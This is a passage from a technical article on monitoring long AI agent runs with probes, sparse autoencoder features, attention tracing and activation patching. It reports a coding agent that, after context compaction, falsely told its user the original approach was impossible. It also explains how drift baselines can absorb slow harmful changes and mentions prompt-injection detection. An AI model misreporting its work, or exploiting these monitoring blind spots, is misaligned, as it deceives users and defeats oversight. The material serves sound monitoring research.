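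The researchers studied a few conversations, chosen partly because they were extreme, and asking the test question may itself alter the role. But *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a related result for short factual answers. A probe was fitted on the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B and then frozen, and its output changed with the answer the model kept after the user spoke again.

If a probe stops separating positive from negative examples, the information may have disappeared from the layer or moved to another direction. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) distinguishes these cases for fine-tuned models. Frozen probes lost performance, but probes retrained on the new activations recovered most of it, so the information had usually moved. The same check works within a run if the analyst has labelled examples from late in the context.

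### What carries over when the context is cut

Agent software usually intervenes when the context reaches 90–95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). The usual method is compaction, in which the model writes a summary and continues from a new, shorter context. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a typical form:

new context = fixed prompt + new summary + most recent turns, word for word

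The recent turns can mislead an analyst because their words stay the same but their activations change. The model has to process them again because the text before them has changed, so a hook captures these tokens twice. Their positions may also drop from around 900,000 to below 30,000, which undoes any drift that depended on position.

The table shows the effects of the common ways of cutting a context. Some sliding-window methods renumber positions within the cache instead of continuing the original numbering.

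| What happens | Positions | Cached keys and values | Activations | Running statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The window slides | Usually continue | Only recent ones remain | New tokens only | Continue, and log when the window first filled |
| The server evicts selected cache entries | Usually continue, with gaps | The selected ones disappear | New tokens only | Continue, and log each eviction |
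| The software clears old tool results | Later text moves forward | Reusable before the first gap | The model recomputes everything after the gap | Keep both |
| A summary replaces old text | Restart after the fixed prompt | Reusable for the fixed prompt only | The model recomputes the recent turns | Keep both |
| A new session starts from notes | Restart | Reusable for an identical opening only | All new | Reset, and save the old state |

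"Keep both" means closing the running state for the old context, opening one for the new context, and maintaining a separate one that covers the whole run but skips repeated tokens. Accumulated evidence of misconduct, such as a CUSUM total, should carry over every boundary, including a new session. Otherwise an agent could avoid an alarm just because its context filled up. The baseline subtracted from each new score, however, should be the one for the new context.

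Old activations are worth analysing before the context is cut or summarised, and an analyst can use each compaction to trigger a save of the final stretch. Zhoubian and colleagues list irreversible loss among the main risks of evicting cache entries, and summaries carry the same risk. *KVMem* (2026) notes that two different histories can produce the same summary. If the rest of the context also matches, the model computes the same activations, apart from rounding, so later probes cannot reveal which history occurred. The software also has to choose what to keep before the needs of later steps are known, and, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes, repeated compaction can only discard more.

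A jump in a statistic at a boundary may reflect a real change in the agent's plans. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) examined a coding session in which the agent had settled on a solution but not yet built it. After its first compaction, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told its user that the original approach was impossible. The researchers reran the session from just before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. They also compared three compaction methods, with 35 runs of each. The agent kept to its plan about twice as often with their own method, which preserves everything the agent has visibly written, as with a model-written summary or a rival tool.

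That example covers one session, and other properties may change little when the context is summarised. Across the 169 compactions in their sessions, Ding and colleagues found an average change of −0.03 on their scale from 0 to 3. An analyst should therefore check separately how each probe behaves at boundaries.

### Why fluent output does not prove access

A model with a sliding window may lose an instruction without any visible sign. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*, tested this with a cache of 2,048 tokens and a stream of 128,000. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token, and recall by placing random facts in the text and asking about them later. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%.

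| What the model keeps | Perplexity at 128,000 tokens, relative to 2,000 | Recall from 16,384 tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| The latest 2,048 tokens | 5.40 | 25% |
| The first 4 tokens and the latest 2,044 (StreamingLLM) | 1.04 | 25% |
| Recent tokens and a learned fixed-size memory | 1.08 | 46% |
| StreamingLLM's cache and a searchable store of old text | 1.05 | 78% |
| Everything | 1.00 | 96% |

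Keeping the first four tokens restores fluency because models learn to give these positions a lot of attention, whatever they contain. The model computes the keys and values for those tokens before it reads the later text, so they contain no information about it. StreamingLLM recalled 97–98% of the facts inside the window, but only 26% at a distance of twice the window's length. Keeping eight initial tokens instead of four made no difference, while doubling the cache raised recall at that distance to 91%.

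Cao and colleagues also test whether the model can recall an earlier fact separately from whether it can base a decision on it. At twice the window's length, StreamingLLM scored 36% on the decisions, where guessing gives 33%. With the searchable store, the model recalled 89% of facts at that distance but made only 85% of decisions correctly.

Smooth running means and steady probe scores are no better evidence than fluent text that a model can still access earlier context. One test for access gives the model two copies of a stream that differ in one earlier value, and counts the value as retained only if the answer changes to match. An auditor can run this test on a replay that follows the original cache rules. The test also guards against counting a value as retained when the model only guessed it or repeated what the surrounding text made likely.

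### Detecting drift during a run

A practical first step is to keep separate statistics for each segment of the run. The analyst starts a new segment at every context boundary and whenever the kind of text changes, for example from tool output to the model's own writing. The analyst can then compare late tool output with earlier tool output instead of with the opening prompt. A mean and variance for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking take 57 KB, so 100 segments take under 6 MB.

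Past benign runs provide a baseline for each range of token positions. If the first range covers 1,000 tokens and each later range ends at twice the previous limit, 11 ranges cover a million tokens. After a compaction, the analyst goes back to the baseline for the range that matches the new positions.

To catch sudden changes, the analyst can compare a fast exponential average of the probe's scores with a slow one. Suppose the fast average uses α = 0.01, which halves a score's weight after about 69 tokens, and the slow one uses α = 0.0001, which takes about 6,900. If the scores rise by 1 and stay there, after 500 tokens the fast average has risen by 0.99 and the slow one by 0.05. This gap of 0.94 is much larger than the noise in the gap, which has a standard deviation of about 0.07 if the scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Correlated scores make the noise larger.

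A gradual rise is different. For a steady rise, the gap settles at about

gap ≈ rise per token × (1/slow α − 1/fast α)

If the same rise of 1 takes a million tokens, the gap is 0.000001 × (10,000 − 100), or about 0.01. That is a seventh of the noise, and the slow average has risen by almost the full change.

The baseline has to adapt, or harmless drift will cause false alarms. But an adapting baseline also absorbs slow harmful changes, such as an agent becoming steadily more willing to hide its mistakes. No choice of α can solve this, because harmless and harmful changes may happen at the same speed. A second, frozen baseline at least keeps the total change visible. The analyst can let the adapting baseline move up to a set distance from the frozen one, say 0.3, and require a person to review the run before it moves further.

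Fixed reference texts can help that person decide. At intervals, the analyst copies the run's current state, adds a short text with a known label, scores it and discards the copy. The copy is needed because added text can shift the run's later scores. Martorell and Bianchi found that inserting a question shifted probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, even when the question was only about the length of the previous answer. Because of this shift, the analyst should compare reference scores only with earlier reference scores, not with scores from the run itself. Scoring forty 30-token texts every 50,000 tokens means processing an extra 24,000 tokens in a million-token run, or 2.4%.

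Some of the texts should be about the run's own subject. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the probe would have seemed to still work if it had been tested only on general science questions. In the table's example, positive texts score +3 at the start of the run and negative texts score −1.

| Later positive score | Later negative score | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
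| +3 | −1 | No drift | Keep the threshold |
| +4 | 0 | The average has shifted | Raise the threshold by 1 |
| +1.2 | +0.8 | The information has weakened or moved | Train a second probe on late activations |
| −1 | +3, on the run's subject only | The direction has reversed with the role | Ignore scores on that subject |

An auditor can test whether length alone caused a shift by scoring the same texts after filler as long as the real run, as Ding and colleagues did. If the shift also appears after the filler, it comes from position. Otherwise, it comes from the content of the run.

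If the run's scores rise by 1 while the reference scores stay the same, the rise comes from what the model is reading or writing, and the baseline should not be adjusted to cancel it. If both rise together, the cause is usually harmless drift, but a model that has taken on a harmful role might also process the reference texts differently. Someone has to read the segments where the rise began, because these two cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

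## Reducing a long run to sparse autoencoder features

Unlike a probe, which scores one property that the analyst chose before the run, an SAE can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. But a long run produces more feature activations than anyone can read, so the analyst has to summarise them.

### Features per token

An SAE's encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *f* of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from that list. Apart from notation, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

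*f* = σ(*Ex* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

Each row of the matrix *E* detects one feature, and the matching column of *D* is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction *x̂*. The vectors *a* and *b* are learned offsets. The function σ sets most strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the *k* largest. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*.

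The number of entries to read is

entries = tokens × active features per token

A run of 100,000 tokens with 50 active features per token gives 5 million entries. At 8 bytes each, they take only 40 MB, compared with 1.4 GB for the activations of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. But someone who read one entry a second for eight hours a day would need 174 days to read them all. Many of the entries would also be uninteresting. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that many features describe syntax or the particular tokens used.

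One common choice of σ, BatchTopK, keeps the strongest features across a whole batch, so on a live server one user's tokens can change which features are active for another's. llamascopium's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to an open-source training library, recommends replacing the batch rule with a fixed threshold after training. The threshold is the average of the smallest strengths that the batch rule kept.

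### Training an SAE from a stream

SAE training can itself be a one-pass analysis, with the SAE's weights as part of the running state. However, neighbouring tokens have similar activations, and training on them in their original order can give poor results. SAELens, another training library, uses a buffer to mix them:

1. Collect activations from many texts until the buffer is full.
2. Shuffle the buffer.
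3. Train on half of it, one batch at a time.
4. Refill the empty half with new activations and shuffle again.

Its example uses a buffer of 100,000 activations and batches of 4,096. If each text has 1,000 tokens, the buffer holds 100 texts and a batch contains about 41 tokens from each. Without shuffling, a batch would come from only four or five texts, and each update would shift the dictionary towards their subjects. If neighbouring activations had a correlation of 0.9, the unshuffled batch would have an effective sample size of only about 216.

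A buffer that is too small leaves much of this problem unsolved. The example buffer in llamascopium's guide holds 16,384 activations, or about 16 such texts, so each batch contains about 250 tokens from each text. Even a buffer of 100,000 activations can be too small for long runs, because a single million-token run would fill it ten times. An analyst can avoid this by filling the buffer from many runs at once, for example with 500 tokens from each of 200 agents.

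The number of different activations used in training also matters. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on stored activations from Llama-3.1 8B, repeating smaller stores more often so that the amount of training stayed the same. With 128 million training tokens and a dictionary of about 16,000 features, an SAE trained on one million activations repeated 128 times explained 58.0% of the variance, compared with 63.9% for one trained on 128 million different activations.

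A small store can miss rare features entirely. If tokens are independent, a store of a million activations has a 37% chance of containing no example of a feature that occurs once in a million tokens. The SAE then can't learn that feature, however many times it trains on the store.

The benefit of more data levels off. With a budget of 1.28 billion tokens, the smallest dictionary needed only 20 million activations to come within half a percentage point of its best result, and a dictionary eight times larger needed 160 million. At 8 KB per activation, 20 million take 164 GB, while the full 1.28 billion would take 10.5 TB. Koriagin and colleagues chose these sizes based on reconstruction, and some other measures of feature quality did not improve with more data.

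A single run is therefore a poor source of training data, so an analyst will normally use an SAE already trained on other texts, which are usually much shorter than the run.

### Errors at late positions

An SAE trained on short texts may work poorly on a long run. In early tests, an SAE trained on 128-token texts worked well up to about 200 tokens in a late layer, but hardly beyond 128 in the first layer. *Priors in Time* also found that activations use more directions at later positions, so a dictionary trained on early positions may lack some of the directions it needs later.

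A more recent test shows that the usual error measure can exaggerate the problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* evaluates a released SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open model, on texts of three lengths. It reports the share of variance the SAE fails to explain, both in total and after removing the direction along which activations vary most. Massive activations dominate that direction.

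| Text length in tokens | Variance along the main direction | Unexplained in total | Unexplained outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The total error grows fivefold, but the error outside the main direction falls slightly. The SAE reconstructs the main direction almost perfectly, so

total unexplained ≈ (1 − share along the main direction) × unexplained outside it

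For the shortest texts, this gives 0.124 × 19.4% = 2.4%. Massive activations probably occur only a few times per text, so they make up a smaller share of the variance in longer texts. The total error then rises even if the SAE reconstructs everything else just as accurately.

The new test doesn't overturn the early results, which came from a different SAE and also measured how well the model predicted text when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's activations. The new test covers one SAE for a small model and averages over all positions up to 2,049. No published test seems to cover positions in the hundreds of thousands.

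The total can also hide a large error in a run of any length. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Released SAEs for Qwen3-8B have a different problem because their developers filtered out very large activations. At one layer, an SAE left 102% of the variance unexplained, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Excluding the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations reduced this to 24%.

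An analyst should therefore check whether the SAE was trained on massive activations and, if it was not, skip the tokens that have them. During the run, the analyst can track whether reconstruction gets worse by keeping a running mean of the squared error outside the main direction for each range of positions. Dividing each mean by the variance outside that direction in the same range makes the ranges comparable.

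### Three ways to describe a turn

An analyst can list the features at every token of a turn, keep one number per feature for the whole turn, or average the activations and find the features of the average. The encoder's first step is linear, so an averaged activation gives each feature the average of its values before σ. The last two methods differ in whether σ removes weak values before or after averaging.

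Suppose a turn has 100 tokens, and a feature counts as active when its raw value is above 2. A steady feature has a raw value of 3 on every token. A brief feature has a raw value of 20 on one token and zero on the rest. A third feature alternates between 5 and −5.

| Output | Steady | Brief | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features at every token | 3 at 100 tokens | 20 at one token | 5 at 50 tokens |
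| Maximum per feature | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| Mean per feature | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Features of the averaged activation | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first output has 151 entries, and the others have at most three. The maximum keeps the brief feature but doesn't show that it was active only once. The mean makes it look negligible, and averaging the activations removes it.

Averaging first also takes the least compute, because the SAE runs once per turn, whereas the other methods run it at every token. The analyst needs to keep only a running mean of the activations.

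### Turn-averaged SAEs

An ordinary SAE reconstructs averaged activations badly because it was trained on single tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained one on averaged activations instead. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and about 1.6 million assistant turns from real chats, with a mean length of 168 tokens. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with about 128 active at a time. The table gives the squared error divided by the average squared length of the input, so always predicting zero would score 1.

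| SAE | Error on averaged activations | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Trained on turn averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The nested SAE trains half of its features to reconstruct the average and the whole set to reconstruct single tokens.

Der and colleagues expected averaging to favour broad properties such as topic and style, because these persist across a turn while details of single tokens tend to cancel out. In one example, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and answered 95. The top per-token features were about digits and arithmetic, but the turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for wrong answers to such puzzles.

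They then compared the methods on 2,000 turns, using feature descriptions written by a language model. To test discrimination, a judge model used the descriptions to pick the right turn out of ten. To test coverage, it chose which of two lists better matched a 24-part summary of the turn, with parts such as topic, tone and purpose. The per-token lists ranked features by maximum or summed activation. Within a single turn, the sum gives the same ranking as the mean.

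| Features listed | Right turn picked out of ten | Average win rate on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Highest maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Highest sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |

The win rates include comparisons with the nested SAE, which did badly on coverage. Anthropic reports that the judge preferred turn-averaged features to per-token features in 77% of direct comparisons, and the full paper gives 79.7% against the features with the highest maxima.

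The coverage test favours turn-averaged features, because the summaries describe whole turns and the model that wrote them was told not to quote or paraphrase the text. The result also depends on the judge. When the researchers wrote the start of the judge's answer to fix its format, its preference for turn-averaged features over those with the highest maxima fell to 50.6%, about chance. A second judge model preferred turn-averaged features either way. Turn-averaged features also scored highest on a text-similarity measure that needs no judge, at 0.663 against 0.647 for sums and 0.617 for maxima.

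The evidence for long texts is weaker. Anthropic says the improvement extends to turns 150 times longer than the average in training. That claim rests on two documents of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, which the researchers selected from around 50 and treated as single turns. For a paper on drawing grass in computer graphics, the turn-averaged list included a feature for computer graphics and the per-token list did not. These examples show that the method can work at such lengths, but not how often it does.

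Averaging features over a turn loses the order of events. An agent that asks for permission and then deletes a file may look much like one that deletes the file and then asks. Averaging also loses most of the exact wording, which may be why turn-averaged features did worse at picking out the right turn. Brief events contribute less to the average as turns get longer. Twenty tokens about hiding an error make up 12% of a 168-token turn but only 0.07% of a 27,000-token one.

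An analyst can limit this fading by averaging over shorter stretches, but that leaves more to read. At 128 features per stretch, a million-token run cut into 168-token stretches gives about 760,000 entries. Cutting it into 180 turns gives only about 23,000, but each average covers about 5,500 tokens.

### Features that persist across tokens

Temporal SAEs still describe every token, but they encourage some features to stay active across neighbouring tokens. Bhalla and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for such high-level features. They add a loss for each token, shown here in one direction only:

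loss = −log(e^(similarity to the previous token) / sum of e^(similarity to each candidate))

Only the high-level features of each token are compared with those of its true predecessor and of the predecessors of other tokens in the batch. The loss is 0.85 if the similarity is 0.9 for the true predecessor and 0.1 for three others, and it rises to 1.39 if all four similarities are equal. Minimising the loss therefore favours features that persist within a text and differ between texts. Training needs each token's predecessor, so the buffer shuffles pairs of neighbouring tokens instead of single tokens.

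In Gemma-2-2B, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, about the same as ordinary SAEs. Its high-level features changed less from token to token, with a score of 0.10 against 0.13 to 0.14 for ordinary SAEs. In a sequence of unrelated passages joined together, the strongest features mostly switched at the boundaries. Some stayed active in later passages, so an analyst can't assume that an active feature describes the current text.

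*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found the same scores for the high-level and low-level features in Gemma-2-2B. But in Pythia-160M it found that the high-level features changed more, the opposite of what Bhalla and colleagues had reported.

Their own method learns how long each feature should persist:

new state = λ × old state + (1 − λ) × strength at this token

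This is an exponential moving average with α = 1 − λ and a separate λ for each feature. It stores only one number per feature, which suits a one-pass analysis. Most of the learned λ values made features fade quickly, and a few made them fade slowly. The slow features tracked the subject of the text well but were harder to describe from their strongest examples.

Luo and colleagues tested whether slow features could help detect prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions in text that an agent reads. They replayed agents' transcripts through Gemma-2-2B and trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text. Up to 350 tokens later, the probe still worked better on slow features than on fast ones or ordinary SAE features, where its performance fell towards chance.

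The state alone can't preserve such a signal over a long run. The method limits λ to 0.999, so without new activity a state keeps at most 70% of its value after 350 tokens and 0.005% after 10,000. The test also shows only what Gemma computed while reading the transcripts, since Llama-3.3-70B wrote them.

### Features over whole Diplomacy games

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to find out how an agent's behaviour changed during training. The agent, based on Qwen3-235B, was learning Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. The researchers sampled 1,800 games of about 50,000 tokens each from two training runs, and used 900 from the successful run for most of their analysis.

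They fed the text to Gemma 3 27B in windows of 1,024 tokens, each starting 512 tokens after the last, and applied a released SAE with 262,000 features to Gemma's activations rather than the agent's. The features can therefore show patterns in what the agent wrote, but not what the agent computed or how Gemma would have processed a whole game.

The researchers kept up to 100 features per token, which gave 6 billion entries. They discarded entries for tokens outside the agent's own output and reduced each feature to four numbers per game: whether it was ever active, and its maximum, mean and sum. They then looked for features whose values rose or fell as training progressed.

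The length of a game can affect all of these numbers except the mean. The sum grows with length, so if games became longer during training, many features would seem to become more active. The maximum also tends to rise with length. Whether a feature was ever active becomes uninformative in long texts, because a feature that is active at random on one token in 10,000 would appear in 99% of 50,000-token stretches.

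A language model described the selected features and grouped similar ones into broader hypotheses, for example that the agent spoke more like Napoleon as training went on. To test a hypothesis, Yan and colleagues gave a judge model two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. Knowing the hypothesis significantly improved the judge's accuracy for 26 of 29 grouped hypotheses, 9 of 20 based on single features, and 3 of 14 that language models produced by summarising the games.

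Three developers of the game environment ranked the sources differently, finding 90% of the hypotheses from summaries helpful, compared with 85% of the grouped hypotheses and 63% of those from single features. In a second study, people tried to use the hypotheses. Only some of those from SAE features helped them, and most of those from summaries did not. However, adding selected hypotheses to an untrained agent's instructions raised its game score by 14.2%.

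## Tracing attention and causes across a long context

SAE features can describe each part of a run, but they don't show which part led to which. Suppose an agent reads a hidden instruction on a web page at token 12,000 and acts on it at token 200,000. To show the connection, an analyst has to link activations 188,000 tokens apart. This is hard in one pass because nothing marks token 12,000 as important when it arrives, and its activation has been discarded by the time the instruction has an effect. Full attention patterns would record the link, but they are far too large to store at this length.

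The model can act on the instruction so much later because its KV cache still holds the keys and values from token 12,000. An analyst can use the same cache, or a replay that rebuilds it, to search backwards from the effect.

### Computing attention block by block

For each new token, an attention head multiplies the token's query by every earlier key to get a score. An earlier token's weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the tokens, and the head's output is the weighted average of the tokens' values. FlashAttention computes this output without storing the full attention pattern. It reads the keys and values one block at a time and keeps the highest score so far (*m*), a running sum (*Z*) and a running total of weighted values (*U*).

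new *m* = the larger of old *m* and the block's highest score

new *Z* = e^(old *m* − new *m*) × old *Z* + sum of e^(score − new *m*)

new *U* = e^(old *m* − new *m*) × old *U* + sum of e^(score − new *m*) × value

The output is *U* / *Z* after the last block. Subtracting *m* prevents overflow, as in the attention probe described earlier. The table shows four tokens in two blocks.

| Block | e^score | Values | New *Z* | New *U* | *U* / *Z* |
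|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 and 1 | 1 and 5 | 0.5 × 1.5 + 1.25 = 2 | 0.5 × 7.5 + 2.25 = 6 | 3 |

The direct calculation, (2 × 3 + 1 × 9 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 8, also gives 3. *Beyond the Utterance* (2026) uses the method on long speech recordings and notes that it is also faster, because the GPU doesn't have to move the full pattern between its memories.

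The output doesn't show which tokens received attention. A head that attended only to the first token, whose value is 3, would also have produced 3, but that token's actual weight was 25%. The algorithm can't record final weights as it goes, because each new block changes the earlier ones. The first token's weight was 67% after block 1.

An analyst can recompute a single attention weight from saved queries and keys only by also having the logarithm of the full sum of e^score, which is one extra number per token and head. The weight is then e^(score − saved number). The analyst can check a suspected link this way, but finding an unsuspected one still requires searching all the query-key pairs.

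### The Stream algorithm

Stream, from Rosser and colleagues, speeds up this search by comparing blocks of tokens and discarding most of them early. A block of 32 tokens is about a sentence long. For each block of queries, the algorithm looks for the *k* blocks of keys with the highest scores.

1. Divide the key blocks into *k* branches of equal size.
2. Cut each branch in half, which gives 2*k* smaller branches.
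3. Score each one by the highest query–key product in its first permitted block.
4. Keep the best *k* and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every branch is a single block.

Take a text of 256 tokens, divided into eight blocks, and let *k* = 2. Suppose that comparing the last query block with every key block would give the following scores.

| Key block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
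|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The algorithm starts with blocks 1–4 and 5–8 and splits them into four pairs. It scores each pair by its first block, which gives 6, 2, 3 and 5, so it keeps blocks 1–2 and 7–8. In the next round it compares those four blocks individually and keeps 1 and 7. It never checks block 4, which has the highest score, because block 3 had a low score. The shortcut works best when neighbouring blocks have similar scores, so a single odd sentence in unrelated text is a hard case for it.

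Rosser and colleagues use a binary search to find the smallest *k* at which the model, run with only the selected links, still generates the same first two tokens. A 10,000-token text has 313 key blocks, so the search takes about nine runs, each taking less than twice as long as an ordinary forward pass. They leave the first three layers unpruned because attention there is denser.

Stream's running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, and its memory use grows in proportion to that length. It takes much less time and memory than storing full patterns, but it needs every earlier key, and the search for *k* needs several replays, so it isn't a one-pass analysis with a fixed-size running state.

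### What Stream found

| Test | Model | Length in tokens | Links pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about mathematics | DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-1.5B | 3,000–10,000 | 97–99% |
| Finding a fact (the "needle") in unrelated text | Gemma 3 1B | 1,000–20,000 | 90–96% |

On the reasoning traces, the masks took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full patterns. Pruning 99% of links reduces memory only 100-fold. Most of the saving comes from recording each 32 × 32 block as one entry, so the record can't show which of the block's 1,024 token pairs mattered.

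Rosser and colleagues also compared a mask just large enough for the model to find the needle (*k* = 6) with one that was too small (*k* = 3). In a 1,000-token text with the needle about halfway through, the links found only in the larger mask ran from the needle through two blocks shortly after it, and through the last few blocks before the output. The information seems to reach the answer partly through other tokens, and a search for direct links from the answer would miss this indirect route.

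The method becomes less reliable as texts get longer. With stronger pruning, the model failed to find needles near the end of contexts above 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to the fixed *k*, the number of links each query block keeps. At *k* = 6, the 12th query block keeps half of its possible links, and the 300th keeps 2%. This explains why late blocks lose more, but not why the needle's position matters, since the final question has the same number of candidates wherever the needle is. Late needles may be harder to find because the blocks that pass on their content are also late. The amount of pruning that led to the failures is also unclear, because a larger setting prunes more according to the paper's text but less according to its formula. The heads that seemed most important also differed between lengths.

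A two-token match shows that the remaining links are enough for the model to choose the same two tokens. The match means less when those tokens are easy to predict. If the needle is a random number that the model writes digit by digit, a guess gets two digits right only 1% of the time. In a reasoning trace, nearby words often determine the next one. If the model could predict each token from nearby text 80% of the time, it would get two in a row right 64% of the time without any distant links. In the paper's check, the model typically recovered the whole output once two tokens matched, but this may not hold for much longer outputs.

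The match also doesn't show that the model used the remaining links, since Stream keeps *k* key blocks for every query block whether or not all of them are needed. Nor does it show that the discarded links were inactive. If two passages state the same fact, the model may normally attend to both but need only one. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for Stream, which also leaves out the MLPs.

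### Thought anchors

Stream's test on reasoning traces attempted to recover an earlier finding about thought anchors, sentences with an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in 20 solutions to mathematics problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

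Their main method was resampling. For each sentence, they had the model write the rest of the solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set they kept only the versions in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. They then compared the final answers:

importance = sum over answers of *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is an answer's share of the outcomes without the sentence, and *q* is its share with the sentence. If two answers each come up half the time without the sentence, and 90% and 10% of the time with it, the importance is 0.51. If the shares don't change, the importance is zero.

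Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence. Calculations had less, probably because an earlier plan had often already determined them. A simpler test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, reversed the ranking, putting calculations first.

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for anchors in the attention patterns. They averaged the weights between each pair of sentences and found "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to planning, reconsidering and self-checking sentences. In a third test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed.

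Both measures agreed only weakly with resampling. The rank correlation was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But an analyst who uses attention to choose where to look will miss many influential sentences. Stream has the same limit, because it approximates the attention patterns rather than the results of resampling.

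Resampling takes too much compute to replace attention in long runs. Resampling one of these solutions takes about 14,400 continuations averaging half its length, or 30 million tokens in total. The number of tokens grows with the square of the length, so a million-token run would need about 1.7 trillion. An agent's tools would also have to respond again in every continuation.

Once the analyst has identified the receiver heads, tracking them during a run takes little memory. As the model generates each token, the capture system adds that token's attention weights to a running total for each earlier sentence. For 16 heads and a million tokens, the totals take about 2.2 MB. The analyst should divide each total by the number of tokens that came after the sentence, because early sentences have had longer to receive attention.

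### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a model's output. The analyst runs the model on two versions of a text, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and measures how the output changes. In an example from *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" makes the model less likely to answer "Seattle". If restoring one original activation makes "Seattle" more likely again, that activation carried information about the city.

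The main difficulty is the number of tests rather than memory, because the analyst needs only the activations to be copied. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a full sweep needs a forward pass for every component, and *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) adds that the number of passes also grows with the number of tokens. Testing each of Kimi K2 Thinking's 61 layers at each of 250,000 tokens takes 15 million replays. At 18 seconds each, the replays would take almost nine years on one server, or about half as long if every replay starts from the patched token.

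Patching a long run also requires the two versions to line up, so the altered passage should have the same number of tokens as the original. The analyst usually keeps all later text fixed and measures the probability the model assigns to it, because if the model generated that text itself, one changed token could lead to a completely different run.

Patching one place at a time can miss causes that work together. If an agent has read the same false claim on two websites, removing either copy alone may change nothing, although removing both would. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single patches miss. In one idealised case, a cubic polynomial describes the effect of two patches, *x* and *y*. Three of its ten terms (*xy*, *x*²*y* and *xy*²) are zero unless both patches are present. With five patches, testing each patch alone misses 40 of the 56 terms.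 In 171 of 185 test runs on three language models, the predicted interaction was over ten times more visible when both places were changed at once.

### Gradient attribution and checkpointing

Gradients can estimate the effect of many patches from a single run. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) wanted to know which of about 2 million SAE features had caused a bad response. They estimated the effect of resetting each feature to its average level:

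change in loss ≈ −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − average *a*) · *d*)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the response's probability, *a* is the activation, *d* is the feature's direction, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *a*. If *g* · *d* is −0.2 and the feature is 5 above its average, resetting it to that average would raise the loss by about 1, making the response about 2.7 times less likely. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at every token.

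The formula assumes the gradient stays the same throughout the change, which may not be true for a large change. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore steered the model with the 100 highest-ranked features to check whether its behaviour changed. More of these features changed its behaviour than in a set of 100 chosen because their activity differed most between a misaligned model and an aligned one.

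*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by running the model with and without the passages and using the actual change at each step. For example, if an operation squares its input and the input rises from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, which predicts a rise of 12. Dividing the actual change in output by the change in input gives a slope of 4, which predicts exactly 8. The contributions of all the masked tokens then add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability. A negative contribution means the token made the response less likely.

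The backward pass creates the memory problem that streaming is meant to avoid. It starts at the output and works back to the first layer, so it needs activations from the forward pass at every layer and token. For 250,000 tokens of Kimi K2 Thinking, storing the residual stream alone takes 219 GB.

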